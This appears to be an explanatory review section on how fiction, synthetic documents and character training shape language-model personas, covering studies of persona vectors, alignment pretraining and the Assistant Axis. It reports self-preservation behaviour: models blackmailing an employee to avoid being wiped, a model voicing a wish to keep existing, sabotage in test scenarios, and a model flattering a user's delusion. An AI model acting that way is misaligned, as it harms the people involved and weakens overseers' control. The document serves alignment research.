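Trope counts, combined with other evidence, could still help estimate the prior probabilities of two characters that fit the fine-tuning data equally well. Nobody appears to have tested a forecast based on such estimates against persona vectors.

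Vetter and colleagues have come closest. They first identified features that cause harmful answers in four open models. Raising the activation of the strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Google's Gemma 3, made the model give harmful answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then searched a million web documents from the Olmo 3 training data for the text that most strongly activated 23 of these features, and found descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of sarcastic opinion writing.

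How often a feature was active in the documents did not predict how much harm it caused when raised ($r = 0.17$). This is evidence against simple counting, but not very strong evidence. With only 23 features, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5. The sample also had equal numbers of documents from each of 24 topics, so its rates differ from those in the full corpus. And a feature for "Machiavellian strategist" is only roughly comparable to a trope.

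In a more informative experiment, they next fine-tuned three of the models on the human-written documents that had activated the harmful features, turned into replies to invented prompts. Harmful answers stayed below 5%, and many of the other answers became incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same documents, led to 10.4% harmful answers in Gemma 3, with far less incoherence. New questions and answers inspired by random documents led to 4.0%.

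Both the villainous content and its form matter, though Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style made the difference. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the role of assistant, which a villain's biography on a fan site doesn't do. If they are right, a useful count would have to separate text in which an AI or an assistant behaves like a villain from text that merely has a villain in it.

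### Who a model becomes if it isn't an AI

In all these experiments, the training data pointed to some character, however indirectly. *What am I, if not an AI?*, a May 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, instead used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to stop describing themselves as AI, without specifying what they should be.

Mistral's persona became a Catholic American woman, usually called Maria and usually an immigrant or the child of immigrants. Llama's personas varied more, but most were working-class Americans who spend a lot of time outdoors. Llama consistently answered questions about an ordinary day as a park ranger named Emily. When a question ruled out being human, Mistral answered as a house cat and Llama as various wild animals. When a question insisted that the model was artificial, Llama answered as a cyborg with a story about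 how it got its implants, while Mistral still answered as Maria.

The training also changed how both models answered 40 political and social questions. Their answers became more direct and, on most topics, more progressive. The original models had mostly avoided taking a position, so part of the progressive shift may be an existing leaning that became visible once they stopped avoiding the questions.

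Maria and Emily are probably not the most common people in the training text, since park rangers can't be that common. The reward also affected the result. Another language model scored the replies, with 60% of the score for not mentioning AI and the rest for being engaging and coherent. Before the score included engagement, the models gave only flat denials. Describing a faith, a family and an outdoor job makes a reply engaging without mentioning AI.

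Each persona also comes from a single training run. Reinforcement learning tends to reinforce whatever happens to score well early on, so a second run might have given Mistral a different persona. Ten runs per model, with the scoring varied, would show whether Maria is a stable fallback or a result of chance. The experiment shows that these models can fill in a detailed character when the training leaves it open, but not what determines which one.

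### Side effects of deliberate character training

Developers usually specify the character they want. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous workshop submission from 2026, tests what else changes when they do. It compares 11 versions of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, each trained to follow a short list of principles for one trait, such as humour, sycophancy, being loving or deliberate misalignment. Language models then compared the versions' answers to moral dilemmas and judged which better fitted each list.

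The scores use a scale like chess's Elo ratings. Training for a trait raised the score on that trait by 156 points on average, which on this scale means a score about 2.5 times the original model's. The side effects on other traits were sometimes as large. The version trained for sarcasm gained 140 points on misalignment, more than the 115 gained by the version trained to be misaligned. Every version except the one trained for goodness scored lower on goodness than the original model, including the one trained to be loving. The version trained for goodness gained only 15 points on that trait, probably because the original model already came close to matching that list.

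The list for sarcasm looks fairly harmless, so a person reading it might not have predicted the link with misalignment. But several of the ten features that Wang and colleagues found to produce harmful answers in GPT-4o respond to sarcasm, which suggests the link. This modestly supports forecasting from activations, though nobody made the forecast beforehand.

The judges may have exaggerated the link, since a sarcastic answer to a dilemma can seem callous even when the advice is good. But when the researchers put the list for sarcasm in the model's instructions instead of training the model on it, the judges found no such link. They treated those replies as an obvious performance, whereas the trained version's sarcasm was subtler. The judges included the trained models themselves, and a model trained to be misaligned may not be a reliable judge. Human ratings of a sample would help check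 the judges' assessments.

Side effects also occur in products. OpenAI found that rewarding creature metaphors in its chatbot's "nerdy" persona led the chatbot to mention goblins in conversations unrelated to that persona. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why some habits spread like this while others stay in the context where developers trained them.

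Researchers trained copies of two small models, each on one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins, and under one of 15 system prompts, the instructions that come before a user's message. For each of the 120 trained models, they compared how often the habit appeared under its training prompt and under the others. Habits learned under a prompt like "You are a helpful assistant" tended to spread widely to other prompts. Habits learned under a prompt that moved the model's activations further from its default persona tended to stay with that prompt. This distance, measured before training, correlated with how confined the habit was to its training prompt, at 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

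That accounts for roughly half of the variation in the first model and a third in the second. It predicts how far a habit will spread but not which other traits will change with it, so it would not have revealed the link between sarcasm and misalignment. To test the cause directly, Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to answer under an unusual prompt as it would by default, which moved that prompt's activations towards the default persona. Habits that the model later learned under the prompt spread more widely.

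## Experiments that change the stories in the training data, 2025 to 2026

Developers fine-tune models that have already learned from many stories about machines. To find out whether those stories affect the Assistant, researchers have to train a model on altered text and compare it with one trained on the original. Only a few teams have done this, because it usually means training several models, which is expensive.

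### Counts of villainous AIs

*How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, a 2025 article in the newsletter Stat Significant, used a model to label more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries. AI characters appear in nearly 15% of this decade's mainstream films. They are villains roughly half the time, a share that has barely changed in seventy years. The article gives no error rates for the labels, so readers can't correct the figures for labeling mistakes.

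Like the trope-wiki counts, this one counts works, not training text. The share of villains among the AIs in training text could be well above half if films like *The Terminator* have inspired more writing than films about helpful robots. It could also be well below half, since a lot of writing about AI is only about whether software works.

### Self-fulfilling misalignment

In March 2025, Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed that text about badly behaved AIs makes models trained on it behave worse. This idea, known as self-fulfilling misalignment, applies to science fiction and to research papers and blog posts that predict AIs will deceive people. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner calls the idea "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is likely real.

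Models can pick up behaviour from descriptions. Transformer mentions a model that researchers fine-tuned on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". The model answered in German when a prompt identified it as Latent's AI. An early version of Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own published research. Both cases involve specific factual claims or transcripts, so they don't show that a general impression from films would have the same effect.

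A science fiction writer who commented on the article objected that an AI may not need stories to learn to resist being switched off. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off, and a capable model might work that out without ever encountering HAL.

*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* makes a different objection. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI development goes badly. The group says its own writing adds very little to the thousands of existing stories about good and bad AIs. If the effect turns out to be serious, it would rather have companies clean the training data than have people stop discussing the risks.

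### Tracing an answer to its training text

Some evidence for a link between HAL and chatbots is older than Turner's essay. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used influence functions to estimate which training passages had made a model's answer more likely. The method estimates what would happen if a passage $z$ counted slightly more in training:

$$I(z) \approx -\nabla f^{T} H^{-1} \nabla L(z).$$

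Here $\nabla L(z)$ is how the loss on the passage changes with the model's parameters, and $\nabla f$ is how the log-probability of the answer changes with them. The matrix $H$ reflects how strongly the rest of the training data constrains the parameters. If a model had only one parameter, with $\nabla f = 2$, $H = 6$ and $\nabla L(z) = -3$, the influence would be $-2 \times (-3)/6 = 1$, so the passage would make the answer more likely. Real models have billions of parameters, so Grosse and colleagues had to approximate $H$ and could search only part of the training data.

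One of the traced answers came from a 52-billion-parameter model. A user told it that it would be shut down, and it replied that it would like to continue existing. The most influential passage was about HAL 9000. The second most influential was about a man dying of thirst in a desert who comes face to face with a snake, and it contains no machine. The model could therefore have learned about wanting to survive from human characters as well as from rebellious machines.

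Influence scores are also only estimates, and nobody appears to have checked them by removing the HAL passages, retraining the model and asking the question again. Later work has mostly used attribution for more practical purposes. In 2025, Pan and colleagues used it to find and filter unsafe training data, and Jaburi and colleagues used it to reduce emergent misalignment.

### What novels add to an encyclopedia

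Fiction could affect language models even when it has no machines in it. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) tested how novels change what BERT learns when it is trained to fill in hidden words. They trained two versions on 2 billion words each. One used only Wikipedia, and the other used 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels from Smashwords, a self-publishing website.

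Roland and So first hid words in Wikipedia articles that neither version had trained on. The Wikipedia version predicted 65% of them correctly and the mixed version 63%. But the mixed version was consistently better at about two dozen words, including "you", "her", "could", "know" and "want". It was worse at names such as "Michelle" and "Ronnie". Filling in "her" often requires keeping track of someone mentioned earlier, so they conclude that novels helped the model follow a person through a text.

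The two versions also generated very different sentences. The Wikipedia version generated sentences about elections, hockey semi-finals and birds' nests. About half of the mixed version's sentences included dialogue, and another quarter described what characters did or thought.

Finally, Roland and So hid words in novels that neither version had trained on. The average loss was 2.38 for the Wikipedia version and 1.66 for the mixed one, which corresponds to a gain of

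$$\frac{2.38 - 1.66}{\ln 2} \approx 1 \text{ bit per word}.$$

On average, training on fiction roughly doubled the probability that the model gave to the right word. The passages with the largest gains, one from each of 50 authors, all had at least two characters, and often one of them was working out what another intended. In a romance, for example, the heroine sees the hero clench his jaw and concludes that he wants to argue.

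So novels give a model a lot of practice with people who want things and guess at each other's motives. Training on 500 million words of interviews or forum arguments might also have improved the guesses for "you" and "want", so the experiment doesn't show that fiction is the only source of this practice. It also didn't measure a persona, because neither version of BERT was an assistant.

### Adding good and bad AIs

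Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested Turner's hypothesis much more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained on 50 billion tokens. The models differed in how much text about AI they received and whether the AIs in it behaved well.

They removed such text with a keyword filter, which dropped any document that contained a term like "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills" or "dangerous". They adjusted the filter until it caught all 230 relevant documents in a hand-labelled set of 529, and they accepted many false positives.

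The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, but this figure doesn't measure how common the rebellious machine is, because much of the flagged text was technical or journalistic. One example is a news report about a university discussion of military ethics, which mentions a robot that looks for land mines.

To measure behaviour, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question puts an AI in a dilemma and offers a good action and a bad one. For example, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

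For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and behaves badly, and about as many in which it behaves well. The documents included news stories, research papers, science fiction passages and film plots. They made up about 1% of the training tokens for the models that received them throughout training. In pretraining alone, that was 5 billion tokens, or the length of roughly 40,000 novels. This supports the AI Futures Project's point that one more story hardly matters.

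The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents for them. The table gives the share of bad choices on both sets. "End" means a short extra round of training after midtraining.

| Text about AI | Base model, articles | Base model, textbook | After post-training, articles | After post-training, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
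| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Bad examples at the end only | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Good examples at the end only | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the unchanged base model's 45% shows a weak preference for the good option rather than a habit of scheming. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, because the researchers presented the options in both orders. The unchanged model had the strongest bias toward options in a particular position, so some of the improvement from filtering could come from the filtered models relying less on the order of the options.

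For the same reason, the 51% is weak evidence that bad examples cause harm, especially since the textbook result didn't change. The late additions are much stronger evidence, because 67% and 74% are well above guessing and the effect also appears on the textbook questions.

Among the models that received their documents throughout training, good examples had the largest effect, much larger than that of filtering. Adding filtering to the good examples reduced bad choices in the base model only a little further, from 9% to 4%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained without any text about AI has not learned how an AI should act in a dilemma, while many of the good examples show an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it.

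Only one model was trained per condition, and the margins of error cover only changes in prompt wording. Random variation in training could therefore explain a gap of six points, though it is unlikely to explain one of 36.

The good examples also had a fairly narrow effect. Scores on ordinary personality traits such as extraversion hardly differed between the base models. All the models became broadly harmful when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and the good examples gave no consistent protection. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by two to four points.

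### The reversal after post-training

All the models went through the same post-training, which included safety examples. Afterward, the unchanged model made bad choices 35% of the time. The model with bad examples throughout made them 27% of the time, also less often than the filtered model. The same happened on the textbook questions and when the models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless.

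This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the persona selection model, in which post-training shifts the probabilities of characters learned in pretraining. If the same post-training lowered the odds of the bad character by the same factor in every model, the models would stay in the same order. As a rough illustration, we can treat each rate $p$ as the probability of a bad character, which gives odds of $p/(1-p)$. The odds fell from 0.81 to 0.54 in the unchanged model, a factor of 0.66, and from 1.03 to 0.37 in the model with bad examples, a factor of 0.36. The same training therefore reduced the odds almost twice as much in the model that had seen more bad AIs.

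Tice and colleagues suggest, based on earlier work on toxic text, that a model that has seen many examples of a behaviour may represent it more distinctly, making it easier for later training to suppress. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the models that received bad examples late ended up about ten points worse than the unchanged one. The amount may matter, since these models received about a tenth as many bad examples, or the examples may have been too recent for post-training to override.

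Oddly, the model with bad examples throughout had already improved sharply early in midtraining, although the share of bad documents had not changed. Tice and colleagues found no obvious mistake in their set-up and have no clear explanation. The reversal could be an accident of one training run. Repeating the training run a few times would help settle this, at a cost of roughly $35,000 per model.

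Of the three models given bad examples, the one given ten times as many behaved best. If this reversal is real, it weakens the case for forecasts based on simple counts.

### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Most of these added documents resembled dense articles rather than stories. Tice and colleagues also tried two sets of stories during midtraining. One contained 5,219 public-domain tales rewritten to include a good AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. The other contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was a special symbol.

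Both sets did much worse than the articles about dilemmas. The second set did somewhat better than the unchanged model when the prompt identified the model as the being in the stories. But the models trained on stories were also trained on filtered text, which lowers the rate by itself. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the tokens in fiction describe scenery and other characters, and that models this small may struggle to apply a lesson from a gentle story to a serious dilemma.

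Anthropic had more success with stories in larger models. In tests with invented scenarios, Anthropic had found that Claude 4 and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how they reduced this problem.

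Kutasov and colleagues generated 14 million tokens of clearly fictional stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. They trained a base model on these stories and then on ordinary chat transcripts, and trained a comparison model on the transcripts alone. The stories significantly reduced bad behaviour in the tests, even though they weren't about blackmail or similar traps. The paper shows the size of the reduction only in a chart.

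This experiment is the clearest evidence that stories about AI can help, because it added only stories. But the comparison model got no other text in their place, so stories about honest humans, or essays about the same principles, might have worked just as well.

A larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, but this result doesn't separate the effect of the stories from that of the documents. In a more informative comparison, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to the other documents. These stories show an AI with good "mental health", for example one that sets boundaries or copes well with criticism. Adding them reduced bad behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have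 the same effect. The extra 30 million tokens could also account for some of the gain.

Chats about ethical dilemmas were a more efficient remedy than stories. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on three million tokens of chats in which a user faces a dilemma and Claude gives careful advice cut its average rate of bad behaviour from 22% to about 1%. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution better, and without that step the rate was 19%. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations similar to those in the tests reduced the rate only to 15%, compared with about 3% when the examples also contained good ethical reasoning.

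This suggests that a useful story would include the character's reasons. Kutasov and colleagues say they use fiction to include such reasons, since a narrator can describe a character's thoughts. A count of heroic and villainous AIs would leave those reasons out.

### Whether science fiction caused the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 resorted to blackmail because its safety training had gaps. Nearly all of that training consisted of chats, while the tests had the model act on its own with tools such as email. They suggest that in this unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, most likely from science fiction.

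Their best evidence comes from changing the AI's name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, though it still often misbehaved as Claude. This supports the idea that safety training had attached partly to the character of Claude, and that the model behaved differently when it wrote as someone else. The test doesn't show where the behaviour under other names came from.

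Science fiction is only one possible source of the blackmail behavior. Blackmail over an affair is also a standard plot in crime novels and soap operas, where the blackmailers are human. The scenario with Kyle gives the model a threat, a secret and an email account, so even a reader who had never encountered a fictional AI might guess what comes next. Stories about good AIs reduced the problem, but this doesn't show that stories about bad AIs caused it, because many kinds of good example could counteract a habit learned elsewhere.

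A direct test would remove science fiction, and little else, from the pretraining text of a model capable enough to take the blackmail tests. The keyword filter in *Alignment Pretraining* also removed a lot of non-fiction, and the models in that study were too small to act on their own with tools. For now, the explanation is a reasonable hypothesis with modest support.

### A commentator from the start

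The documents in both studies mostly describe AIs from the outside. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* instead tests adding comments in the voice of the desired assistant throughout pretraining. The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. The researchers selected all documents that a classifier rated as harmful, plus an equal amount of harmless text, together about 10% of all documents. They inserted a comment, 53 tokens long on average, into each selected document. Another language model wrote the comments according to a constitution, judging in the first person what the document had said so far.

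One model received these comments throughout pretraining, another received the same comments only in midtraining, and a third received none. All three then had the same post-training, with answers in the commentator's style.

The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas that the comments had not targeted. The model trained with comments from the start chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the model trained with no comments. Adding comments only in midtraining did not improve results on these dilemmas, though it did make the model better at resisting attempts to get around its rules. The researchers also ranked the values behind the models' choices. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest for the model trained with comments from the start, while learning and creativity ranked highest for the others.

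In a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the advantage over the model with no comments was only about two points. The advantage may grow with scale, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Most of the gain on the dilemmas disappeared when post-training used the original answers from the source datasets instead of answers that matched the commentator's style.

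The result on timing seems to conflict with the other two studies, where additions late in training worked well. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the late documents described nearly the same dilemmas as the test, which may have made the tested behaviour easier to learn quickly. That can't explain the success of Anthropic's stories, which weren't about the tested situations. Anthropic's models were much more capable, so they may generalise better from a late addition, but nobody has tested the same stories at different stages of training in models of different sizes.

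### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that the model learned the answers to the test instead of absorbing a character. In *Alignment Pretraining*, each question about an article had thousands of documents that described a similar choice and how an AI made it. A model could learn from them that the option in which the AI reports a problem is usually right, without becoming more honest in general. The textbook questions rule out direct copying, but they cover the same subjects as the article questions, and the same model wrote both sets in the same format. The training also didn't protect against later bad advice, which fits this explanation. It works less well for Anthropic's stories and for the comments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which improved behaviour in situations they didn't describe.

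Non-fiction may also matter more than fiction. The keyword filter removed machine-learning papers, company news and essays about AI risk as well as films about killer robots, so we can't attribute the drop from 45% to 31% to the absence of villains. Using separate filters for fiction and everything else would help show which matters more. If removing the non-fiction had the larger effect, a count of fictional AIs would miss most of the training data's influence.

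The style of training text could also affect a persona. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, trained 11 copies of Llama 3 8B on different kinds of text, such as court opinions, classic literature and programming forums, without selecting for characters. They gave each copy a personality questionnaire and measured features of its training text, including sentence length, variety of vocabulary and the share of sentences that are commands. They conclude that these features cause personality traits, and that frequent commands lead to extraversion.

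Their own figures don't support the second claim. The mathematical text had by far the most commands, but the model trained on it scored 2.99 for extraversion, below the original model's 3.33. Across all 11 copies, the correlation between commands and extraversion, calculated from the published numbers, is about −0.3. This is the opposite of the claimed direction, though with so few models it could easily be chance. Wang, Zhuang and Liu explain the exceptions with other features, such as pronouns and changes in sentiment. With five features, five traits and 11 models, one can nearly always find such an explanation afterwards.

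Most scores are also close to 3, the middle of the scale, and answers to individual questions differ by more than a point on average. The texts differ in subject as well as style, so even a strong correlation wouldn't show that style was the cause. Researchers could test the effect of style by rewriting the same documents with more or fewer commands.

Style can't easily explain the main result in *Alignment Pretraining*, because the same language models generated the good and bad documents, in the same formats and about the same dilemmas. The two sets differ mainly in what the AI does and why, so the gap between 51% and 9% is the closest thing to an isolated effect of how text portrays AI. However, the comparison isolates the effect of an AI's conduct rather than of an archetype. The documents mix fiction with non-fiction, and no version has a human in the AI's place.

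*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* isolates the effect of who is speaking. In the smaller experiment, the researchers rewrote the comments in the third person, and the benefit on a test of the constitution's rules almost disappeared. At least for models of that size, it seems to matter whether the desired assistant is speaking or someone else is describing what is right. A corpus count would also need to record the speaker, since a thousand descriptions of an honest AI may not have the same effect as a thousand remarks in its voice.

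None of these experiments isolates the effect of the rebellious-machine archetype. Researchers could do this by writing one set of stories in four versions, in which the main character is either an AI or a human and either betrays the others or helps them. They would train several models on each version and give them all the same post-training. If only the stories about a treacherous AI made the Assistant behave worse, that would be strong evidence that the archetype matters. If the stories about a treacherous human did as much damage, the problem would be villains in general, including those in crime novels. The stories would have to avoid the situations used in the tests, so that a model couldn't do well or badly just by remembering the plot.

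## Locating finished models among characters, 2026

After training models on different stories, researchers still have to find out which characters the finished models resemble. Two teams tried to do this in 2026. In January, Lu and colleagues recorded three models' activations while they played hundreds of roles, and looked for the Assistant among those roles. In September, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues asked 22 models to rate themselves on the 464 traits used in the map of 2,000 fictional characters (*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, 2026).

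### From 275 roles to a map

Lu and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up a list of 275 roles, including consultants, gamers, oracles and hives. They then took each model through the same steps:

1. The model played each role under five different instructions and answered 240 questions under each, which gives 1,200 responses per role. Different characters should answer these questions differently. One asks what the character thinks of people who take credit for others' work.
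2. The model also gave 1,200 answers as itself, with no instruction or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".
3. Another language model judged whether each response was fully in role, partly in role (the model still called itself an AI) or not in role at all. The researchers dropped the responses that were not in role.
4. They averaged the activations at a middle layer over the tokens of the remaining responses. A role with at least ten responses of both kinds got two vectors, one for "fully" and one for "partly", so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.
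5. They ran principal component analysis (PCA) on these vectors.

PCA works like the singular value decomposition used to map the fictional characters, except that it first subtracts the average vector. Its components therefore describe how the roles differ and leave out what they share.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (7, 1) for a consultant, (7, 3) for a tutor, (1, 1) for a bard and (1, 3) for a ghost. The average role is (4, 2), and subtracting it leaves (3, −1), (3, 1), (−3, −1) and (−3, 1). The first component is the direction of the first number, which accounts for 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of the variance. If activations average (8, 2) when the model responds as itself, subtracting the average role gives (4, 0). This places the Assistant slightly beyond the consultant and the tutor on the first component and in the middle on the second.

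Real activations have thousands of numbers, but a small number of components explain most of the differences between roles. The first 4 components explained 70% of the variance in Gemma, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Lu and colleagues call the space of these components persona space. In 18,777 responses to ordinary chat messages, the components explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations. Much of the rest presumably reflects the subject and grammar of the response.

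### The Assistant at one end

The first component is nearly the same in all three models. Lu and colleagues compared how strongly each role aligns with it and found a correlation above 0.92 between any two models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters are at one end, and evaluators, analysts and consultants are at the other. The models agree less on the remaining components. In Qwen and Llama, the second component separates swarms and hives from individuals such as teenagers, while in Gemma it separates bartenders and chefs from theorists.

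The Assistant is almost at one end of the first component. If the two most extreme roles on each component are placed at 0 and 1, the Assistant is 0.03 from the nearest end on the first component and at least 0.27 from either end on each of the next nine. Lu and colleagues ran PCA on the role vectors alone, so the method didn't force the Assistant to an end.

They also compared the Assistant's activations directly with those of each role:

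| Model | Roles nearest to the Assistant | Roles farthest from it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer | fool, zealot, poet, hoarder, narcissist |
| Qwen 3 32B | interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator | poet, leviathan, pirate, comedian, eldritch being |
| Llama 3.3 70B | generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer | procrastinator, fool, hoarder, narcissist, zealot |

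Most of the nearest roles are jobs rather than archetypes, and few novels have a summarizer as the hero.

Lu and colleagues used a simpler direction, the Assistant Axis, in their later experiments. They computed it by subtracting the average of all the fully in-role vectors from the average vector for the model's responses as itself. At the middle layer, the cosine between this axis and the first component was at least 0.71 in every model. That is high for vectors with thousands of dimensions, though it allows an angle of up to 45 degrees.

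The first component may be strong partly because of how the researchers built the list of vectors. At least 102 roles in Llama and 188 in Qwen had both a "fully" and a "partly" vector. In the "partly" responses the model calls itself an AI, so the component may partly reflect whether a response mentions being an AI. Running PCA on the "fully" vectors alone would show how much this matters. It can't be the whole explanation, because Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles and found a similar first component, with "calm" and "methodical" at one end and "flippant" and "mercurial" at the other.

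Writing style may also influence the axis, since a model playing a ghost writes eerie monologues and one playing a consultant writes bullet points. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that some of the features that move a model between the Assistant and a role also move it between the Assistant and storytelling. The axis may therefore partly measure the difference between fiction and practical prose.

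The choice of roles also affects the components. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used a different list of personas and found a first component that runs from a persona that refuses requests to a frustrated one. Its third component runs from a persona that uses emoji to one that writes in capitals. A list with many ghosts and leviathans will produce a large component for how unlike an assistant a character is.

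Steering gives better evidence that the axis concerns identity as well as style. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that a lab at Alibaba had developed it. When Lu and colleagues steered its activations away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often made the models' answers mystical. For example, Qwen, as a debugger called C-17, said it prayed to the god of the code.

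### Drift and how to limit it

Lu and colleagues used the axis to track the three models during long conversations. Other AI models played users with invented backstories in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They moved well away from it when a user talked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature.

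A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual slide. That message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next response's position. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the models near the Assistant end and could bring them back to it.

A model also moves away from the Assistant when a user asks for a story in a rougher, more ironic voice, so the movement isn't a fault in itself. Lu and colleagues found that models in roles far from the Assistant were more likely to answer a later harmful question harmfully, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the angel and the demon were about equally far away, and the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis measures how unlike the Assistant a character is, so an auditor would need other measurements to tell whether that character is dangerous.

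Some of the drift was clearly bad. In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered a new theory of AI consciousness and said their relatives were worried. Qwen replied that the user was "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

To prevent such replies, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for how Assistant-like the activations could be, a method they call activation capping. If $h$ is an activation, $v$ the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ the minimum, the new activation is

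$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\, 0).$$

In the example with two numbers, let $v = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 6$. An activation of (3, 5) has a projection of 3, which is 3 below $\tau$, so capping changes the activation to (6, 5). An activation of (7, 5) stays the same. Unlike ordinary steering, capping doesn't change a response that is already close enough to the Assistant.

Capping at several layers at once reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts chosen to bring them out. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed. In a replay of the conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen was more measured and didn't encourage the delusion. The researchers picked the best of many settings, apparently using the same tests, so the figures are probably slightly too favorable. None of the four ability tests involves creative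 writing, which a minimum level of Assistant could easily harm.

### How early the map appears

If pretraining creates the map, a base model should already have it. Lu and colleagues tested this with the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which Google has released. They ran the finished model's role-play text through the base model and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the finished model, so post-training had changed them only a little.

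This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the base model was only processing existing text. The ghosts and the Assistant already sounded different in that text, and any competent reader would represent the difference. The result shows that the base model can tell these characters apart along nearly the same directions, but not that it would produce such an Assistant by itself.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues added the Assistant Axis from the finished models to the activations of two base models, then had them continue openings such as "My job is to". The continuations described therapists, consultants and other helpers more often, and religious callings less often. The axis therefore seems to draw on representations of helpful humans that the base models already had. However, both base models date from 2024, and some of their pretraining text may have come from earlier chatbots.

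*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* looked much earlier in training, using 17 saved versions of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. The researchers extracted persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. A base model doesn't follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex, for example as someone who intends harm, and had the model continue stories about what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet.

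Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may have existed earlier, but the method works only once a model can write coherent text. The vector for evil reached its full effect almost immediately, while the one for humour barely worked by the end of pretraining.

The earliest vectors could still steer the finished model, but their cosine similarity to the final ones was only about 0.3, an angle of roughly 73 degrees. That is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions, but most of the direction still changed later. The researchers found much the same in Apertus, another open model, whose earliest saved version comes 1.4% of the way through pretraining. But most of its vectors for evil from before the last part of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished model.

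Olmo 3 could represent a few traits very early in training. Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis of 275 roles on these early versions, so we don't know when the Assistant Axis forms.

If the axis depends on training text, it should also vary by language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted it from Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, using a sample of 30 roles and 50 questions. The axes from two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.97. The cosine between the English axis and those of other languages ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili, and tended to be lower for languages with less text on the web.

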